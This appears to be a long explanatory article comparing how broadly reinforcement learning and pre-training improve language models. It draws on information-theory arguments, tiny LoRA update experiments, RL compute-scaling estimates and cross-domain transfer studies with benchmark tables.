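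Gains in translation seem to have depended on both general language ability and exposure to the specific language. The GPT-2 team had tried to remove foreign-language pages, and a later check found only 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. That is about 500 times less than earlier systems used to learn translation without paired sentences. GPT-2 still beat several of those systems when translating from French into English, scoring 11.5 BLEU, but it scored only 5 from English into French. A little French was enough when the model could rely on its excellent English to write the answer, but writing in French required more French text. GPT-3 showed the same imbalance with Romanian, scoring 39.5 into English and 21.0 from English.

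Brown and colleagues described a range of ways GPT-3 might do a task, from having seen examples just like the test in training, through recognizing the same task in a different format, to learning the skill entirely from scratch at test time. They didn't know where GPT-3 fell in this range and suspected that it varied by task. Copied test questions, at least, were not the main reason for its scores. A bug in their filter had left some test material in the training text, so they rescored each benchmark without the suspect items, and most results barely changed.

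The gains from pre-training probably came partly from the breadth of the training data and partly from generalisation. Web text contained the ingredients for nearly every task, including vocabulary, facts, formats and many worked examples, and the models learned to combine them fairly well, which is a real form of generalisation. The translation results suggest that this worked best when the ingredients were common.

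### How coverage changes the comparison with RL

The logarithmic formula shows how coverage alone could make gains broad. Suppose it holds for text skills, with b equal to ten points, and that the training text contains a million examples of one skill and a thousand of another. If a developer collects ten times as much text of the same general mix, both skills get ten times as many examples, so both scores rise by ten points. An outsider who tested only the first skill would be right to expect progress on the second, even though nothing transferred between them.

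Now the developer spends the same effort on contest mathematics instead. The mathematics score rises, and without transfer the other scores stay where they were. The model may be learning in just the same way in both cases. What differs is the data. (The formula compares concepts within a single collection, so using it to predict what happens as a collection grows is an extrapolation. A skill with no examples at all would gain nothing.)

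If the gains from pre-training were broad mostly because its data covered many subjects, then a mathematics-only RL run that fails to improve legal writing doesn't show that RL generalizes less well than pre-training. Pre-training on mathematics papers alone might have failed too. A fair test would leave the same subjects out of both kinds of training. GPT-2 and GPT-3 don't provide that test, because OpenAI was trying to leave out as little as possible.

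If GPT-2 became broad because its web pages already covered most subjects, the precedent Amodei cites would be weaker. A few thousand environments that leave out most subjects shouldn't be expected to have the same effect, so developers would have to supply much of the breadth themselves, one kind of task after another. That would take a lot of data, because performance on a skill grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, and each further step takes ten times as many examples as the last.

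On the other hand, RL starts from a model that has already learned about this wide range of subjects, so a general habit such as checking one's work could improve its performance in thousands of them at once. Training experiments are needed to find out whether it does, since the history of pre-training isn't enough to tell.

### GPT-4.5 and a smaller reasoning model

By early 2025 OpenAI was scaling both pre-training, with GPT-4.5, and reinforcement learning, with its new reasoning models. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord writes that GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pre-training as the previous generation. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* says that scaling "unsupervised learning" improves knowledge and reduces made-up answers, while scaling reasoning helps with complex science and logic problems.

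OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, an older general model, and o3-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering. All figures below are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
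| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, with the largest gains in contest mathematics and factual recall. The gains in multilingual questions were small, but GPT-4o had less room to improve there. Testers also preferred GPT-4.5's answers in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of request, so it seems to have improved somewhat at open-ended work. This is roughly the pattern people expected from more pre-training.

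The results for o3-mini were far more uneven. It was 78 points ahead of GPT-4o in contest mathematics, 23 points behind on factual questions and about level on multilingual questions. Within programming, it was well ahead at fixing bugs but well behind on freelance jobs, so its training may have improved only some programming skills.

Differences in model size could explain much of the last column as well as harm from RL could. Small models tend to know fewer facts however developers train them. In the GPT-2 experiments, for example, the largest model answered over five times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models or said which base model o3-mini came from, so GPT-4o's score can't be treated as o3-mini's score before RL.

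The larger reasoning model o1 answered 47% of the short factual questions correctly, more than GPT-4o but far fewer than GPT-4.5. In a later table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, o1 scored 87.7% on multilingual questions, slightly more than GPT-4.5. A reasoning model can therefore do well on both mathematics and broad knowledge. o3-mini's heavy losses are probably due in large part to its small size, although o1's results don't show how much.

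GPT-4.5 isn't purely a product of pre-training either, because OpenAI also changed its architecture and optimisation, and then gave it SFT and RL from human preferences. Scores also depend on how a company runs a test. The first table gives each model's best internal result on the two programming tests, and o3-mini scores 61.0% at bug-fixing there but 49.3% in the later table. That 12-point difference is larger than GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o on the same test.

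The later table accompanied GPT-4.1, another model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. GPT-4.1 beat the larger GPT-4.5 by 11 points in contest mathematics and 17 in bug-fixing. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers because GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key tasks and much cheaper. How a model is trained can evidently shift these scores by as much as the gap between two generations, even when neither is a reasoning model.

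## How much information each kind of training supplies

Ord's case for expecting narrow gains from RL starts with a calculation that, for the same computing power, pre-training can give a model tens of thousands, and sometimes millions, of times as much information as RL. The calculation holds up fairly well, but RL's smaller supply of information limits how much new knowledge it can add much more than how broad its gains can be.

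### Bits per token

In information theory, the less likely an event seemed beforehand, the more information it supplies. An event with probability p supplies −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss supplies one bit and a certain event supplies none. If a language model gives "degrees" a 20% chance of following "Water boils at a hundred", the word supplies −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.3 bits when it appears.

In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord applies this to pre-training. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so a model that starts out treating every token as equally likely gets about 16 bits of information from each token of training text. The figure drops to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and then to about 3 bits for most of training as it learns to use the context.

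An RL attempt graded only as a pass or fail supplies at most one bit of information, however long it is. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem at release and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. Ord uses 10,000 as a round number, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Agents use far more tokens. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of them, so a pass or fail would supply at most about a millionth of a bit per token written.

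Ord checks the pre-training figure against the size of GPT-4, which Ord estimates has about 10¹² weights and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. The weights take up 3 × 10¹³ bits, so they could store about 3 bits per token. This is probably too generous, because it assumes all of that storage is usable. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times what a 10,000-token attempt can supply per token.

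### The effect of the success rate

A pass-or-fail result supplies a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

which weights the surprise of each outcome by how often it happens. At a 50% success rate this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. At 10% it is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.47 bits. At 1%, a success is worth 6.64 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth just 0.0145 bits, so the average is 0.081.

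An attempt of n tokens supplies H(p)/n bits per token. If pre-training supplies 3 bits per token, it supplies 3n/H(p) times as much.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Pre-training's advantage over 10,000-token attempts | Pre-training's advantage over 1,000,000-token attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 times | 3 million times |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 times | 6.4 million times |
| 1% | 0.081 | 370,000 times | 37 million times |

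Ord's own summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the lower end would fit attempts of only a few hundred tokens. All these ratios hold only if a token takes the same computing resources in both kinds of training. It usually takes more in RL, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post. Writing tokens one at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than processing a finished text.

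Patel's 2025 post on the same subject focuses on the success rate. Suppose an untrained model with 100,000 tokens to choose from has to finish "The sky is". Pre-training shows it the answer, "blue", which supplies 16.6 bits. Under RL, the model has to guess a token, such as "halcyon", and learns only whether it is right. Each guess supplies about 0.00018 bits on average, roughly 90,000 times less, even though the answer is a single token.

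Above a 50% success rate, a pass-or-fail result gives a model more information than being shown the answer. But Patel points out that a model takes a long time to reach that rate, because going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computing power as going from one in 100 to one in 10. Most of the progress therefore happens at success rates where RL supplies almost no information, and pre-training has to get the model past them first.

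GRPO also discards the information in any group of attempts that all receive the same reward. With a 1% success rate and sixteen attempts per problem, about 85% of groups contain no successes.

### Partial credit and more relevant bits

Ord treats these figures as upper limits, and partial credit could raise the limit for RL. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory supply 32 bits per attempt, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Even with all 32, a 10,000-token attempt would supply about 1/900 as much information per token as pre-training.

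Closing the gap would take feedback on nearly every step. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that successful reasoning models get this feedback from process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result. That may be true of some systems, but DeepSeek-R1, one of the paper's examples, made its first large gains without having its steps scored.

*How Can LLM RL Work* bases its explanation of RL's success on another of Ord's caveats, that much of what web text teaches is of little use. A model training on a written solution has to predict the author's phrasing as well as the mathematics, and most of the resulting weight changes have little to do with getting the answer right, whereas a reward depends only on success. The post adds that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though such fine-tuning provides feedback on every token,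 and that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. It presents both claims as general experience, without measurements.

Patel conceded a similar point. Web text also tends to leave out the false starts and corrections that led to a finished solution, and RL lets a model practise those steps.

Nobody has a general theory of when pass-or-fail feedback is enough. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as an open question, along with when training fundamentally needs richer feedback.

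### How small an RL update can be

If RL supplies so little information, a very small change to the model should be able to hold everything it teaches. Researchers have tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + γBA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,192.

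Thinking Machines compared LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, with training all the weights. In SFT, small corrections kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity. In RL on mathematics, even a rank-1 correction matched full training. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, a rank-1 correction has about 3 million. The run covered about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt supplied at most one bit, for a total of at most 320,000 bits, so the correction had far more capacity than it needed. A larger experiment with a different model gave the same result. The models trained with LoRA also learned to backtrack and check their work, as the fully trained ones did.

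The limit of about one bit per attempt follows from how the update works. For a given attempt, the weight changes that the advantage multiplies are the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so everything the update contains about the reward comes through the advantage. In symbols,

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

where G is the update, R is the unknown rule that decides which answers earn rewards, and I is the information that one gives about the other. An advantage with only two possible values carries at most one bit. By this count, the first DeepSeek-R1 run supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, a model gets as much from fewer than 2 million tokens of text.

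The limit applies to the kind of RL now common in language models, and Thinking Machines doesn't consider it fundamental to RL. For example, an agent that also learned to predict what its tools would return could learn much more from each attempt.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the correction far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

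The matrices U, Σ and V come from the original weights and describe the main directions in which W already acts. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole correction can depend on a single trained number.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion weights, and the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model solved 76% of the test problems before training. RL raised this to 91% by training 13 numbers and to 95% by training 120. SFT reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The RL run made three passes through the problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 attempts. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could have supplied at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the improvement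 to 91% needed less than a four-hundredth of that information.

The comparison with SFT doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT runs learned from supplied solutions and the RL runs from the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own answers might behave differently. They explain the gap much as the blog post does, saying that a model trained with SFT has to store useful and irrelevant details alike, while the reward in RL shows which features of an answer matter.

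A second experiment used harder problems. It followed the set-up of an earlier study and took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from it. The untrained model's score on GSM8K is 88.2% here, not 76%. The 76.0% that also appears in these results is the score of a smaller model with 3 billion weights. All figures below are percentages for the larger model.

| Test | Untrained | RL on 13 numbers | RL on all weights |
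|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 |

With this baseline, the GSM8K gain shrinks from 15 points to under 4, so much of the headline result may depend on how the researchers prompted and scored the untrained model. Scores on the harder tests still improved a good deal. Training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%.

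Qwen models may be unusually easy to improve in this way. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to do as well, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pre-training may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its first experiments for much the same reason.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a different method and also found that a small correction was enough to match the accuracy of RL models on GSM8K and MATH-500. For each of four pairs of models, a base model and a version of it after RL, the study trained a LoRA correction to make the base model imitate the RL version. The correction used 100 problems and less than 0.5% of the weights.

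### Whether few bits mean narrow gains

The instruction "reason longer and check the work" is 32 characters, or 256 bits as ordinary text. The smallest TinyLoRA update above is close to that size, at 208 bits, so a general habit like this could fit into a tiny update.

Morris and colleagues suspect that their model already had the knowledge it needed and that training taught it only a different style, such as writing longer answers. Their tiny update improved scores on all six tests, from school word problems to competition questions, so the gains weren't limited to a single set of problems. But all six tests were in mathematics, and they warn that the result may not extend to science or creative writing.

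Small updates also have an advantage within a subject, because they leave little room for memorising the training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. If the model makes many attempts at each of m training problems, and the update can be compressed to C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

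accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is about 10 percentage points. With a million bits, it is over 600 points, which makes the guarantee worthless. Zhu and colleagues compressed RL updates in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, and kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of ordinary LoRA training. They could guarantee accuracy 9% to 51% above the base model's.

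However, the guarantee covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. A small update from training on mathematics could leave a model's legal writing better, worse or unchanged. To assess performance on a different kind of problem, Zhu and colleagues have to test the model on labelled examples of that kind, whatever the size of the update.

So a small update may be general, but its size doesn't make it so. Patel gave a reason to expect it to be narrow. A model will often succeed by recognising a familiar type of problem and applying the usual trick, but it may hardly ever step back and think about the best approach. Both methods earn the same reward when they get the right answer, so training reinforces the more common one. On this account, RL can produce narrow habits because the reward doesn't distinguish a good general method from a lucky match, and more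 rewards that are equally crude wouldn't necessarily help.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also predicts uneven gains, but attributes them to the choice of tasks. It favours the coverage explanation of pre-training's breadth, and predicts that RL on a few kinds of task will leave performance on other kinds unchanged or slightly worse. If that is right, spreading RL over more tasks would broaden the gains without increasing the bits per attempt.

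The shortage of information is a much firmer limit on new knowledge. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a thousand possible answers to a factual question. Training on a document that states the answer supplies about 10 bits at once. If the model has to guess and a checker marks each guess only right or wrong, finding the answer takes about 500 attempts on average, even if the model never repeats a wrong answer. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that comes to 5 million tokens for one fact, so teaching a model Swahili vocabulary this way would be too expensive to be practical.

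This is one reason developers now often add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and RL. The model learns to predict text that resembles the work it will later practise, such as records of agents using tools. *How Can LLM RL Work* describes this as a way to supply most of the information in advance, so that RL has to add only a little.

Skills that a model can work out by practice are a different matter. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, yet AlphaZero turned them into superhuman play by spending a great deal of computing power on games against itself. The limit on bits applies to what a model must learn from outside, and a mathematical technique may follow from things it already knows. (Whether RL then adds an ability or makes an existing one reliable is a separate dispute.)

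The scarcity of information in reinforcement learning therefore supports only part of Ord's hypothesis. It is a good reason to expect fewer surprises that depend on new facts, such as unexpected knowledge of Ming dynasty politics. For skills that depend mainly on how a model uses what it knows, training experiments that measure transfer, for instance from mathematics to code, are needed to determine how broad the gains are.

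### What more RL buys

In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord considers results rather than information. He estimates that developers must increase the computing power for RL 10,000-fold to match the improvement from a 100-fold increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME against RL compute and the other plots it against inference compute, each over about a 100-fold range on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but a preprint of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a version that shows the relative amounts. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. The same increase in RL compute raises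 it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, compared with a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The figure is rounded generously. Without rounding, the 60-point climb takes 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or about a 4,300-fold increase. Ord's second source, a chart from the launch of o3, shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. At that rate, the same 60-point climb takes about a 7,400-fold increase.

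Ord then compares o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much RL. The newer model matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the estimate predicts. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord doesn't know how much RL went into GPT-5 and assumes another tenfold increase.

If Ord is right, further progress through RL alone will be very expensive. Earlier studies suggest that a 100-fold increase in pre-training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference. By Ord's rule, the same gain would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL. Developers could afford the first such increase because they started with almost no RL. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts suggested that it had used about as much computing power for RL as for pre-training. From that even split, a tenfold increase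 in RL multiplies the computing power for the whole training run by 5.5, and each later tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL could no longer be scaled up cheaply.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". The figure rests on a few points from the charts of one company, OpenAI, which had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites an experiment, at much smaller scale, in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Because the axis is logarithmic, doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold, which is no worse than the figure for inference.

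Ord wrote that such poor returns fit the small amount of information RL supplies. A reply to the copy of *How Well Does RL Scale?* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this doesn't follow. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative than pre-training, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart but keep the same slope. The slope becomes shallower only if RL gets less informative as training goes on.

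Longer attempts could have that effect. If attempts get longer in proportion to how many the model has already made, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of attempts. Using 100 times the computing power then allows only 10 times as many attempts, which halves the slope. DeepSeek-R1's attempts got much longer during training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's did too.

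A different reader on LessWrong argued that Ord had overlooked the main purpose of RL. In this reader's view, giving an old model more time to think helps only up to a point, and RL raises that point, so the new model can do tasks that the old one would never finish. Ord agreed that RL lets models make good use of longer reasoning, and considers this its main benefit. In one comparison between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 and a reasoning model probably derived from it, RL improved the score only slightly when answers were the same length. Most of the gain came from reasoning that was about 30 times longer, and Ord argued that users have to pay for those extra tokens every time. Epoch AI replies that this expense may not last, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year.

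If RL mainly adds longer reasoning, it should improve performance on any task where thinking for longer helps, and do little for tasks that depend on remembering a fact. The charts can't show whether this is true, because OpenAI has published RL training curves only for the AIME, which show how much computing power it takes to get better at contest mathematics. Epoch AI notes that much of the work on RL since o3 has gone into other subjects, where the same computing power could bring large gains without changing the AIME curve.

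## Training on one subject and testing on others

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used RL to train open models, whose weights anyone can download, on one subject and then tested them on others. RL on mathematics usually improved programming too. Its effects on subjects less related to mathematics were smaller and less consistent, and they depended heavily on the starting model.

### Eighteen released models

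*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models that other developers had trained by RL on disclosed data. It compared each model with its base model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five in law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in the others.

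Both averages depend largely on a few models. Changes in the trained subjects range from −26 to +30 points, and eight of the 18 models got worse in the subjects they were trained on. Five models changed by more than 20 points, either in-domain or out-of-domain. The other 13 gained about 1.5 points in-domain on average and showed an average change of about 0 out-of-domain, which is a milder result than the headline averages.

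Some of the largest changes in score probably reflect the format of the answers more than the model's ability. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 0.5% of a set of basic Python problems before RL and 76.8% after it. Another model's score on true-or-false statements about tables fell from 64% to 7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so that model was presumably not giving its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

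### One subject at a time

The released models differ in their data, methods and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started with a small model (1.5 billion weights) that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. They trained three copies with GRPO on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on questions from other subjects ("knowledge"). All figures are percentages.

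| Test | Before RL | Mathematics RL | Programming RL | Knowledge RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Short Python functions (HumanEval) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Python with software libraries (BigCodeBench) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
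| Law (LegalBench) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Finance (FinBench) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

RL on mathematics raised scores in mathematics and on most of the programming tests. RL on programming helped less with mathematics, and in programming itself it produced a large gain on one test and a 12-point loss on another. Both runs lowered the combined score for law, finance, medicine and tables.

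That combined loss comes mostly from finance. Law hardly moved, and one of the two medical tests improved. Hu and colleagues calculate the combined change as

Δ = Σₜ NₜRₜ (A′ₜ − Aₜ) / Σₜ NₜRₜ

where Aₜ and A′ₜ are the accuracies on test t before and after RL, Nₜ is the number of problems in the test and Rₜ is the number of times they ran it. A single large benchmark can therefore dominate the result. By this formula, mathematics RL changed out-of-domain accuracy by −1.81 points. If each of the 12 untrained tests counts equally, the change is about +0.5. The experiment is decent evidence that mathematics practice didn't help with law or finance, but much weaker evidence that it does general harm.

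In the knowledge run, the model's reward rose by 71% during training, so it was learning something, but its combined score in the knowledge subjects fell while its mathematics improved. Hu and colleagues suggest that the knowledge subjects have no shared way of reasoning, so practice on some doesn't necessarily help with others.

They support this by measuring how similar the subjects are. They had one language model solve 1,470 of the test problems and another label each step of the solutions as planning, calculating, checking and so on. The divergence between the mixes of steps, which would be 0 if they were identical, was 0.18 for mathematics and programming, 0.29 for mathematics and the knowledge subjects, and 0.69 for programming and the knowledge subjects. The low divergence between mathematics and programming is consistent with the transfer from mathematics to programming. But the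 measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge RL helped with mathematics but mathematics RL didn't help with knowledge.

The starting model also mattered. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and by 1.4 points in other subjects. The gap between trained and untrained subjects stayed at about five points, as they emphasise, but accuracy on the untrained subjects now rose instead of falling. Llama's score on the medical exam rose from 20% to 54% after it was trained only on mathematics. It can't have learned that much medicine from mathematics, so it had probably become better at working through a question or presenting an answer.

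Another run trained on 40,000 problems drawn equally from the three datasets. Programming scores rose by 1.9 points, but mathematics scores fell by 3.6 and scores in the knowledge subjects fell by 2.2. Mixing the three kinds of problem was evidently not enough to make a small model broadly better.

### Learning mathematics by RL or by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* whether the training method affects how far skill in mathematics spreads. They tested more than 20 released reasoning models on three groups of benchmarks, four in each. The first group covered mathematics, the second covered other reasoning (programming, science, planning and healthcare exams), and the third covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

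To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index. For each group g of benchmarks, they calculate the average relative gain over the base model,

ΔR_g = (1/n) Σ (R_after − R_before) / R_before

where n is the number of benchmarks in the group and R is the score on each. The index for that group is then

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

An index of 50 means scores in the group rose half as much, in relative terms, as mathematics scores. A negative index means they fell while mathematics scores rose.

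Huan and colleagues list the index for 15 models. On tasks that need little reasoning, it was negative for all nine models trained with SFT, ranging from −3 to −166, and positive for five of the six trained with RL. On other reasoning tasks, it was positive for all six RL models and eight of the nine SFT models.

They then ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with about 14 billion weights that had received only pre-training. They used SFT to train one copy to reproduce a larger Qwen model's correct solutions to about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained another copy on the same problems with RL. All figures are percentages.

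| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
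| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods were about equally good for mathematics and science, but SFT badly damaged most of the other skills. RL improved scores on all 12 benchmarks, including the three not shown here.

The RL model's index was 79.6 for other reasoning and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning, but the raw scores are a better guide. Each index figure depends heavily on one test with a low starting score. Planning rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which counts as a relative gain of 511%, while a 15-point gain in science counts as 35%. Recalculated from the published scores, the index for other reasoning is only about 15 without the planning test, and the index for tasks that need little reasoning is about 5 without the questions about a passage. The index also becomes very large when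 mathematics barely improves, because the mathematics gain is the denominator. For this reason, a second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning.

The SFT copy learned from text that another model had written, whereas the RL copy learned from its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy training. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 concludes that this difference is the main reason SFT did so much damage, and that on-policy training transfers better whether the signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. In one example from the 2025 version, the models had to write a resignation email. The SFT model's answer contained 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, many of them words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", compared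 with 14 in the RL model's answer.

The 2025 comparison also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change, so this difference could account for some of the damage.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hu and colleagues conclude that RL's benefits are largely limited to the subjects in the training data, while Huan and colleagues conclude that RL generalises well. Much of this conflict arises because the two groups make different comparisons. Hu and colleagues compare a model before and after RL, while the main result from Huan and colleagues compares RL with SFT. On following instructions, for example, Huan and colleagues' RL model beat the SFT model by 28 points but the base model by less than one. RL can therefore be much better than SFT at preserving a skill while adding almost nothing to it.

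The starting models explain more of the difference. The 1.5-billion-weight model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and mathematics RL raised its mathematics score by only about 3 points, which left little improvement to transfer to other subjects. The Qwen model had no such training before RL, and its average mathematics score rose from 28% to 54%.

The two sets of results are fairly similar where the tests overlap. Both groups found that mathematics RL helped with programming. In medicine and healthcare, both found small changes, of +2.0 and −2.8 points in one study and +2.6 in the other. Huan and colleagues didn't test law or finance. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether the small effects on distant subjects tend to be positive or negative.

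Training on a subject directly can raise scores far more. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model by RL on healthcare exam questions, and its score on new questions from the same exams rose from 52% to 75%. The comparison with the 2.6-point gain from training on mathematics is only rough, because the models and scoring differ.

To test how much such in-domain gains show about generalisation, Chen and colleagues also trained a copy of the model directly on the test questions. It scored 75.6%, against 75.2% for the copy not trained on them. On a mathematics benchmark, both copies scored 74.0%. They argue that the test questions are too similar to the training questions to measure generalisation. Even within one subject, transfer may work in only one direction. When they sorted mathematics problems by difficulty, models trained on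 hard problems also did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones.

A model's capability before training also affects how far RL transfers. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied this within one narrow field. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables and the probabilities that link them, and the model has to calculate another probability. Some questions ask what observing one variable implies about another (association). Others ask what would follow if someone forced a variable to a certain value (intervention), or what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value (counterfactual).

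Lu and colleagues trained Qwen models of 3, 7 and 32 billion weights on one type of question and tested them on the other types. RL transferred better than SFT in the two larger models but not in the smallest. Before training, the smallest model tried to calculate step by step but rarely succeeded. RL had so few successful calculations to reward that the model learned to answer without calculating.

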